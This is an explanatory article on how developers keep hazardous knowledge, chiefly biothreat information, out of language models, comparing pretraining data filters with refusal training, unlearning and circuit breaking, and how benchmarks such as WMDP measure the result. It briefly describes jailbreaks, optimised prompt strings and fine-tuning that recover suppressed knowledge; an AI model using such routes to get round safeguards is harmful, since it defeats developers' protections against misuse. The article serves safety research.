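# Filtering Pretraining Data, Post-Training and What Base Language Models Know

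## What are a base model, a data filter and post-training?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train it by running text through the program, measuring how badly it predicted that text, and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it (its parameters, or weights) so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Most of what a model can output about chemistry, law or football comes from pretraining, the first and largest round of training, which uses mainly web pages. The result of pretraining is a base model. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude through post-training, which includes all the later training that shapes behaviour.

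Suppose a developer does not want a model to give out certain information, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Data filtering removes documents on that subject from the corpus before pretraining. The developer can instead leave them in and use post-training to make the model decline such requests or stop showing what it learned.

### From web crawl to base model

Many developers publish a finished model but little about how they made it, so the stages are easiest to follow in a model that is documented more fully. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document two models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and release the training data along with the weights.

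The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites, and further rules removed pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and deleting copies and near-copies reduced them to 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted these into 24 topics and graded their quality, which let the team include a higher proportion of science and software pages than the web has and repeat the best pages up to seven times. The team also added academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics and Wikipedia. The final mix had 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from web pages.

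Ordinary cleaning therefore removes most of the original crawl before training begins, but it targets junk and duplicates. From here on, "data filter" means a filter that removes documents because of what a model would learn from them. A well-written virology paper is the kind of document it should catch. The subject the filter targets is called the forget domain, and everything the model should still know is called the retain domain.

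Pretraining is a single exercise repeated trillions of times, predicting the next token. The score is the loss, the average surprise over a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

The actual next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred, so a lower sum is better. Nobody labels facts in the training text. But a model trained on many sentences about the Earth's core can lower its loss by giving "iron" a high probability where that word comes next, and its weights come to store facts as a by-product.

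Annealing, also called mid-training, comes near the end and uses a smaller, more specialised mix of data. For Olmo 3 this mix was 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the main run, with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. Despite the mix's small size, the 7-billion-parameter model's combined mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. A filter that covers the main corpus but not the annealing mix could therefore let back in a good deal of what it was meant to remove. About 6% of the mix was instruction data (tasks with their answers), so a present-day base model has already been trained on some of the material that post-training uses. A short final stage of training on long documents completed the base model.

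An experiment on filtering has to change the data and keep the rest of this sequence the same. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and annealed them on another 50 billion, with and without a filter for biology that could help someone make weapons. Their strong filter, a list of keywords, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The filtered models repeated some of the remaining text so that they still trained on the full 550 billion tokens. Otherwise, a lower score might only reflect less training. The team did no instruction training, so its main comparison is between base models.

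### From base model to assistant

A base model treats a question as text to continue, and post-training trains it to answer by default. Post-training for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate model-written responses to 2.27 million prompts. Preference training then used 200,000 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to about 105,000 prompts and received rewards from automatic checkers or from another model acting as judge. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a newer open model, lists the same stages in the same order.

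Refusal training happens during post-training. In the data that Ettinger and colleagues describe, safety prompts make up about 4% of the supervised examples and 6% of the preference prompts, and the reinforcement-learning set has no safety category. The rest of the data covers mathematics, coding, following instructions and conversation. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 9 days, compared with 47 for everything before it. A developer can revise a refusal rule within days, whereas changing a filter requires pretraining again.

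Some post-training methods, such as unlearning, are meant to do more than make a model refuse requests. Unlearning changes a pretrained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a particular subject, typically by disrupting its internal activity on that subject while keeping it stable on others. Whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it but can't use it depends on what "knowing" means.

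### What it means for a model to know something

In the simplest sense, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly when asked. Most tests measure this, but a model that fails may either lack the fact or have learned it but refuse to answer. A base model may also fail because it can't tell what task the prompt is setting. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, point out that this often happens with short prompts, and find that putting five solved examples before the question gives more reliable results.

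In a looser sense, a model knows something if examples in the prompt or light retraining can get it to answer correctly. Knowledge that shows up only this way is latent knowledge. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions to investigate a gap of this kind, between what a model represents internally and what it reads out.

If a model passes a virology test after being retrained on virology papers, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the material from the papers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also retrained their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to the forget domain. If the virology score rose sharply after that, the new text could hardly be the cause, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. The speed of retraining also helps show how much a model kept. A model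 that regains a subject after a few dozen training steps had probably kept most of it, while one that needs as much text as a model that never learned the subject had probably kept little.

A model can also use facts given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then posed them "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. Good open-book answers require reading and reasoning, which a model learns from the whole corpus, so a filter could eliminate closed-book performance without affecting open-book performance. This seriously limits what filtering can do when a model has a search tool, because the model could look up the missing facts.

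Knowledge is different from propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. A model can know many insults and never write one. It can also comply with a request for a dangerous laboratory protocol and get the protocol wrong. Refusal training targets propensity, while a virology filter targets knowledge, though developers have also tried filtering out toxic language. To reconcile conflicting results, O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering works better on knowledge, because precise facts come from a small set of documents that developers can find and remove, while rudeness or willingness to comply doesn't depend on precise facts.

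### How researchers measure knowledge

The usual test is multiple choice, and the format details matter more than one might expect. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two main versions with a school science question that asks whether the Earth's core is made mainly of basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the ordinary multiple-choice version, the prompt lists all four answers with letters, and the model has to give the highest probability to "B", the letter for iron. In a cloze evaluation, the prompt contains only the question. The tester inserts each answer in turn and records the probability the model gives it, usually with a correction for length, because length alone makes an answer less probable.

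Small base models often cannot handle the lettered format. They may favour "iron" as a continuation and still fail to connect it with "B", so they can score close to chance on multiple-choice questions even when a cloze test detects some knowledge. Larger models do better when they can compare the options. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% in cloze form on a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge and 78.6% in multiple-choice form, with 25 solved examples in the prompt both times. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models, each trained on a different corpus, under two defensible setups that differed in format and several other choices, and the second setup largely reversed the ranking from the first. When two filtering studies disagree, the disagreement may therefore come from how the models were tested.

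Accuracy can also miss gradual improvement. If the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 5% to 30%, its score changes only when that answer becomes more likely than the alternatives. Loss on the answer text falls throughout the rise, which is why Ettinger and colleagues use a version of it for their smallest models. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

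The standard test for the retain domain is MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 four-option questions across 57 school, university and professional subjects. Four of those subjects are close to the biology that a biothreat filter removes, so O'Brien and colleagues report results for the other 53 separately. They also score high-school and college biology on its own to see whether the filter has damaged the model's knowledge of harmless, related biology.

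For the forget domain, most studies use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). To keep the public test from teaching dangerous knowledge, experts wrote four-option questions about its precursors, neighbours and components, and removed sensitive material. That paper counts 4,157 questions, but versions differ in size, and *ICCU* (2026), a study of unlearning, lists 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, whereas one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A low score is stronger evidence of missing knowledge in a base model than in a model whose post-training may have suppressed knowledge it still has.

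Guessing on a four-option test yields 25%, the chance level, so a raw score of 35% represents much less knowledge than it seems to. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study, correct for this by counting only accuracy above chance:

relative accuracy = (filtered − chance) / (unfiltered − chance)

In an invented example, the unfiltered model scores 65% and the filtered one 35%, so the relative accuracy is (35 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 0.25. The filter has removed three quarters of the measurable knowledge, although the raw score fell by less than half. The formula can also make a small change look large. If the unfiltered model had scored only 31%, a two-point fall would count as a loss of one third.

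It also assumes that a model with no knowledge scores 25%, which is false on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. In the invented example, a filtered model that knew nothing about the subject but always chose the longest answer would get a relative accuracy of 0.53, making the filter look about half as effective as it was. To address this, they used two subsets of the questions. One has 868 questions, after removing those that three other models could guess from the options alone, and the other has 1,076 questions suitable for cloze evaluation.

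### Control at the source, or control of behaviour

Chen and colleagues argue for filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data because, once a model has learned something harmful, later methods struggle to remove it fully without impairing other abilities. A jailbreak, a prompt built to get round refusals, can't extract knowledge the model never learned. But someone must decide before training which text is too dangerous, and much of the text in question is also useful for vaccine research or network defence. Li and colleagues add that users who can fine-tune a filtered model may simply teach it the missing knowledge.

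The alternative to filtering is to teach the model everything and then teach it how to behave. One pretraining run can then supply a restricted model for the public and an unrestricted one for approved virologists and security researchers. Li and colleagues favour this arrangement for unlearning. Another argument, which O'Brien and colleagues trace to work by Maini and others, is that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. If so, filtering could make a model less safe.

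If post-training changes only a model's outputs and leaves its knowledge intact, anyone able to retrain the model can recover that knowledge. The case for filtering is then strong, at least for models whose weights are public, provided that filters keep the knowledge out. If a model can learn the subject from text the filter missed, the developer has paid for a second pretraining run and still has to rely on refusals.

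## How is text chosen for removal?

Whether a filter keeps knowledge out of a model depends first on which text it removes. Developers can't read 400 million documents, so they use word lists and small classifiers, both of which make mistakes.

### Filters for quality

Some developers report only ordinary cleaning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an influential early filtered dataset that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They applied rules on length and language much like those for Olmo 3, and also dropped every page containing any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms.

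In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared the corpus with and without that word list. The list cut it from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The share of tokens removed was larger probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to topic clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

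Newer filters have similar problems. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, tested the filters they found, and concluded that reducing harmful text also makes vulnerable groups rarer in what remains. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran the C4 word list and three other filters on web text from 2024. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure may be too high for flagged text in general, because the team picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

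Quality filters may also be useful only while computing power is scarce. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept half the text, requiring only a couple of common English words such as "the" on each page, and the strictest kept 2%. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the full sample and on each filtered version, often for many passes, to find the lowest loss each could yield, however much compute that took. The smallest model did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the full sample, with no sign that more training would change this. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the full sample than on any filtered version. Even adding pages with their words shuffled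 into random order improved the larger models.

The amount of training needed for raw text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before raw text beat the output of a standard filter called RefinedWeb, about three passes through 2 billion tokens and about ten through 10 billion. For a 240-trillion-token crawl, Mohri and colleagues project a crossover near 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. The exact number is unreliable because the projection extends the trend to a corpus 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

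Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that cleaner data lets a smaller model achieve the same loss. They corrupted training text by controlled amounts and proposed this formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Q the quality of the text, with 1 meaning fully clean. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. A filter raises Q but lowers D, so it helps only if the gain in Q^γ outweighs the loss in D^β. RefinedWeb discarded 87% of the sample, which is a large loss for a developer who could have trained on all of it, but a developer with more text than it can train on loses nothing, because the discarded pages would have gone unused anyway. The two findings are therefore compatible.

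Both studies measure how well a model predicts text in general, not what it knows about one subject, so they don't show whether a developer should remove virology. But if developers loosen their quality filters as computing power grows, their subject filters will have to handle a larger and messier corpus. The results with shuffled pages also suggest that large models can learn from text that looks worthless, including fragments that a subject filter misses.

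### Missed documents and lost documents

A subject filter can miss a document it should have removed, or remove a harmless one. Three measures describe how often this happens:

precision = target documents removed / all documents removed

recall = target documents removed / all target documents

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Most classifiers give each document a score, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision.

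The trade-off is much worse when the subject is rare. In an invented example, a corpus has 400 million documents, and 400,000 of them (one in a thousand) concern the forget domain. The table shows one classifier's results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Share of target documents caught | Share of harmless documents flagged | Target documents missed | Harmless documents lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
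| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 86% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 20,000 | 8 million | 4.5% |
| Loose | 99% | 8% | 4,000 | 32 million | 1.2% |

At the middle threshold, the classifier would have an F1 of 0.96 on a test with equal numbers of target and harmless documents. On the corpus itself, the same classifier's F1 is 0.09, because harmless documents outnumber target documents by 999 to one. At that ratio, a 2% error rate on harmless documents means wrongly flagging about 20 of them for every target document in the corpus. The developer has to either leave 160,000 target documents in the corpus or remove millions of harmless ones. Many of the harmless documents removed would probably be useful science, since a classifier is most likely to err on text close to the subject.

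This kind of low precision occurs in practice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a safety classifier that scored web documents for harm and gave 4.7% of them a score of 3 or above, the project's threshold for harmful. When the researchers had a sample re-annotated, 85% of the documents with a score of 3 received a new score below that threshold. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it gives no estimate of recall.

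### A word list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues designed their biothreat filter in two steps. The first uses little compute and runs on every document, while the second uses more and runs only on documents that need a closer look. They started from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as part of the forget domain. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then checked whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if papers from the forget domain accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers, which removed vocabulary common to all of biology. This left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "memory B cells".

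A program then searched all 410 million pretraining documents for these terms. Documents with at most one term stayed in the corpus, and the rest, about 35 million (8.42%), counted as suspect. Requiring two terms makes the rule less crude than C4's, because a news story that names one virus can pass.

The strong filter deletes every suspect document without further checks. The two-step version passes them to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team trained to sort documents into two classes. The labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture transcript or an exam. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web pages that Llama had labelled, bringing the training set to about 198,000 documents. The classifier reads long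 documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so the pipeline removed a document if the classifier gave it just over a 1% probability of belonging to the forget domain. With a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. If that is close to the true share of documents in the forget domain, about eight in nine of the documents that the word list catches are harmless.

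The team tested its own word list and found 98% recall and 44% precision. More than a third of the test documents belonged to the forget domain, a far larger share than on the web, and the harmless ones included pages that the list had already flagged. The 44% is therefore a poor estimate of precision on the full corpus. The recall figure is more useful, though it was measured largely on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them.

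The team's "weak filter" uses only the word list for pretraining and adds the classifier for the annealing mix. It removed 4.96% of documents from that mix, about half as many as the strong filter. To keep the share of science steady, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Even with the classifier, some odd removals remained, including a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting .NET code from copying. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their false-positive rates are probably high.

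Running both filtering steps on the entire corpus took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and about half of that was for generating synthetic examples for the classifier. In a blog post on the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised how little removing so much harmless text affected general test scores. This result moved them towards thinking that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

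### Six ways to recognise weapons text

Chen and colleagues targeted a broader set of topics, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had no labelled documents with which to test a classifier. They compared six methods, some of them variants of one another. The method that needed the least computation scored each document by how densely it mentioned names from a list of those that warrant caution. FastText, a simple classifier, classifies a document by its words and pairs of adjacent words. Two methods used a written description of harmful content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In one, the researchers trained a small language model on labelled examples, and in the other they prompted a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the description.

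The remaining approach compares two models' predictions. The researchers fine-tuned one model on harmful documents or put such documents in its prompt, and left the other unchanged. If the first model predicts a new document much better than the second does, the document probably resembles the harmful ones.

To test the classifiers, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the model trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions. The prompted Sonnet classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Sonnet over the entire corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model to scan it.

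Chen and colleagues also tried scanning all the text with the small classifier and then using Sonnet as a second step. Models pretrained on text filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models pretrained on unfiltered text. The small classifier alone lowered the scores, so the team chose it for the final filter. Adding the list of names to it brought no consistent gain.

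Their main explanation is that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents in the test. A direct answer to a weapons question is easy to tell from a direct answer to a school science question, but a corpus contains a lot of text that falls in between. They also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, so a classifier that learns from examples does better. Chance could account for the rise, because even the unfiltered model scored only 33.7%, not far above random guessing, but it can't easily explain why the classifier with the best test score failed to improve the filter. An F1 score on synthetic documents is weak evidence that a filter will work, and the best check is to train a model on the filtered text.

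### Removing single tokens

Deleting a whole document wastes useful text when only a sentence or two belongs to the forget domain, but models can learn from those short passages if the document is kept. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Their filter removes individual tokens instead. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

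A token filter needs a label for every token, and labelling them all by hand is impractical. Rathi and Radford got their labels using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable theme, such as drug research. They used an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another classified the descriptions as medical or not. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.

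They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens were added. The extension is meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", including words that are harmless elsewhere.

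Labelling the whole corpus this way would mean running a 9-billion-parameter model over all of it, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier combines two language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the words that show whether "virus" refers to an infection or a computer program may come after it. The final version reached a token-level F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, a larger general-purpose model. They also trained a classifier for whole documents, but its F1 of 0.941 is not comparable with these scores because it counts documents rather than tokens.

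Once the classifier has flagged a token, there are two ways to filter it:

- With loss masking, the model still reads the token as context for what follows, but training never rewards it for predicting that token. The text stays coherent, although the model may still learn something from what it reads.
- With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, and the model is not trained to predict the placeholder either. The medical words are gone, and some sentences no longer make sense.

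Token filtering can keep more harmless text than document filtering, as one article in the study's training data shows. The article is about growing plants in water and briefly mentions E. coli and salmonella in fresh vegetables. Suppose it has 1,000 tokens, 20 of them medical. A document filter must keep or remove the whole article, whereas a perfect token filter removes just the 20. Rathi and Radford tested whether token filtering is still better when a real classifier makes mistakes. They trained models of 521 million parameters on text filtered at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered ones were better at predicting biology text than the document-filtered ones.

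A later paper, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), shows that token filtering can still damage knowledge of a neighbouring subject. At 521 million parameters, token filtering raised the loss on answers to medical questions by 2.61, compared with 1.37 for document filtering, but it also raised the loss on biology answers by 0.72, compared with 0.40. This does not contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal damage to medicine, while Glarou and Jaggi fixed one filtering rate for each. A developer who switches to token filtering and uses the extra precision to remove more of one subject can still end up with a model that is worse at a neighbouring subject.

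Even with better classifiers, researchers must decide where the subject ends, and in these studies the tests strongly influenced that decision. Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly by the topics in the medical exams they later gave their models. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from a collection that includes the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. This makes for a clean experiment, but the filter may match the test more closely than it matches the dangerous knowledge. A developer worried about real weapons would have to decide what to remove without a test as a guide.

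## Does a model trained on filtered text lack the knowledge?

Researchers test a filter directly by training two models that differ only in whether the filter ran on their training text, then asking both the same questions. The three main studies cover biothreats, weapons of mass destruction more broadly, and medicine. In all three, the filtered model had less knowledge, but the reported loss ranges from a third of the measurable knowledge to nearly all of it. Differences between the tests explain much of that range.

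### Biothreat questions

The table below compares the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. The exact scores come from the research group EleutherAI's download page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The biothreat columns use the two subsets of WMDP's biology questions (WMDP-Bio) that make guessing harder. Chance is 25% on both, and a low score means the safeguard worked. The last four columns measure general abilities with MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).

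| Model | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Loosest filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 55.3% |
| Circuit breaking, no filter | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 76.5% | 45.8% | 50.5% |
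| Circuit breaking with adversarial training, no filter | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 76.2% | 51.9% | 54.9% |

The strong filter reduced the model's score on the cloze questions to chance. On multiple choice, the same model scored ten points above chance, a margin 42% smaller than the unfiltered model's. The filtered model therefore seems to have either none of the unfiltered model's knowledge of the subject or more than half of it, depending on the question format.

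The strong filter did better on cloze and the weak filter on multiple choice, but neither difference means much, because each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points with about a thousand questions, and the suite has only one model for each combination of filters. The loosest filter removed under 1% of the pretraining documents, yet it eliminated 61% of the lead over guessing on cloze and 28% on multiple choice. A small set of easily recognised documents apparently supplied much of the knowledge. The team had to remove about nine times as many documents as the loosest filter did to bring the cloze score down to chance.

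Filtering barely changed the general scores. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and some of that drop may come from the four MMLU subjects that overlap with the filter's target. The weak filter lowered it by 0.1 points. The weakly filtered model had a higher average over the four general tests than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA, where scores were erratic in these experiments. The unfiltered model's score on it fell from 63% to 47% during annealing, so the gain is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

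Circuit breaking trains small sets of extra weights in six layers of a finished model, so that biothreat text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while harmless text produces much the same activity. It beat every filter on multiple choice. On its own, it did worse than the strong and weak filters on cloze and lost five points on HellaSwag. O'Brien and colleagues also added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted answers, then trains the model not to give them. That version matched the strong filter on cloze and recovered most of the HellaSwag loss.

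Circuit breaking probably lowers multiple-choice scores more than filtering does because the prompt contains four answers about biothreats, and the method disrupts the processing of such text. A filtered model processes the options normally and can rule out those that conflict with the general biology it learned. When the team applied plain circuit breaking to the model with the strong filter, the multiple-choice score fell to exactly 25%, but MMLU fell to 39.5% and HellaSwag to 48.0%.

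Circuit breaking also held up better than filtering when the prompt included 16 solved biothreat questions, but on average it did worse against text strings that an algorithm had optimised to draw out correct answers. For ordinary questions, these results give a developer little reason to prefer filtering, since circuit breaking with adversarial training does at least as well and doesn't require a new pretraining run. The case for filtering depends mainly on what happens when someone retrains the model.

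### What a 33% reduction means

Chen and colleagues tested their weapons filter on models of a "medium" size, using WMDP. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction. The raw fall is 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original score. The larger figure counts only the lead over chance:

unfiltered lead over chance = 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points

filtered lead over chance = 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points

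reduction = (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

The unfiltered model knew little to begin with. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, a score of 33.7% means that it knows 11.6% of the answers, and a score of 30.8% means that it knows 7.7%. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, which scored 52.8% on the full set of biology questions, knows 37% of the answers.

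The starting lead is so small that small errors change the percentage a lot. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. And if a model with no relevant knowledge could reach 28% by noticing patterns in the answers, the same 2.9-point fall would be a 51% reduction. The experiment is good evidence that the filter removed some knowledge, but the 33% is not a precise measure of how much.

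### Right answers without the knowledge

WMDP-Bio does have patterns of this kind. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, well above either of Chen and colleagues' models. Experts tend to add the qualifications that make an answer correct, which may be why the right option is so often the longest.

O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models only the four answer options, without the questions, to see how often they would still choose correctly. Llama 3.3 70B did so 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's result is the most useful of the three because its reported training data ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP became public, so it probably hadn't memorised the test. All three models were right on 405 questions, about 32% of the total, and the team removed these to make the more robust set. One of the removed questions asks what an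 influenza enzyme does. Its correct option is the longest of the four and the only one that gives technical detail about the virus's genome.

The 405 questions still partly test knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 73.3% on them, compared with 49.1% for the strong filter and 56.8% for the weak one. If they measured only skill at taking tests, a biology filter should have made little difference, but the strong filter lowered the score by 24 points, nearly three times its effect on the robust questions. Someone who knows virology is probably better at spotting which of four statements sounds true, even without seeing the question. The robust set therefore excludes many lucky guesses, but also some easy questions that test real knowledge.

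The effect of annealing suggests that multiple-choice scores also depend on familiarity with the format. The annealing data included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instructions and quiz-like tasks. During annealing, the unfiltered model rose from 38.3% to 43.0% on multiple choice and stayed at about 36% on cloze. The model with the strong filter rose from 33.3% to 35.4% on multiple choice and fell from 25.7% to 24.4% on cloze. The changes in the filtered model are small enough to be noise, but the pattern is what one would expect if annealing mainly taught the models to handle lettered options.

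The filtered model might score lower because the filter removed biology quizzes along with the facts, leaving it worse at the test format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after using their word list to remove anything close to the forget domain. The unfiltered model's score on the robust questions rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at about ten points, so the test format did not explain it.

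Cloze tests avoid many of these shortcuts, but they are harder, and a score near chance doesn't prove that a model has no knowledge of the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much better-trained model of similar size, scored 72.4% on all the WMDP-Bio questions but only 46.3% on the cloze version. A model can have learned a fact and still give a higher probability to a wrong answer with more natural wording.

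Chance isn't always the right target either. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a 2026 paper with that title on a post-training method, people rated 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge. The model in that study scored 58% before any intervention. If it lost everything dangerous and kept its usual accuracy on the harmless questions, its score would be:

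(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 30%

A safeguard that brought this model down to 25% would probably have destroyed some harmless knowledge along the way.

### Medical exams and free-text answers

Because medicine is a harmless subject, Rathi and Radford could ask open questions and read the answers. Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. After pretraining, the researchers briefly trained the models on 122,000 general multiple-choice questions to teach them the format, then tested them on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The models trained on filtered text scored around chance on both, whether the filter had removed whole documents or single tokens. Given the extra training, unfamiliarity with the format probably doesn't explain these scores. The base models, tested in cloze form, showed much the same result.

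For the open questions, Rathi and Radford trained versions of the models on 460,000 chat examples and asked them health questions that people commonly search for online. Claude Sonnet 4 judged each answer on relevance, coherence and correctness. According to the paper's text, token filtering made the answers ten times less correct and four times less coherent and relevant. The chart's caption gives "up to" twenty times for correctness and three times for the other two. "Up to" might account for the difference in correctness, but not for the caption's lower figure for coherence and relevance. The safest reading is at least a tenfold fall in correctness and a three- to fourfold fall in the other two. On ordinary requests unrelated to medicine, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, or slightly worse.

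When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with a toxin-producing bacterium. A model trained with loss masking said the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media. A model trained with medical words removed described botulism as a new kind of cell, then repeated the phrase "cell division" until the answer ended. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, both token-filtered models interpreted "cold" as low temperature and compared the two in degrees. One answer about lung cancer recommended regular lung cleaning.

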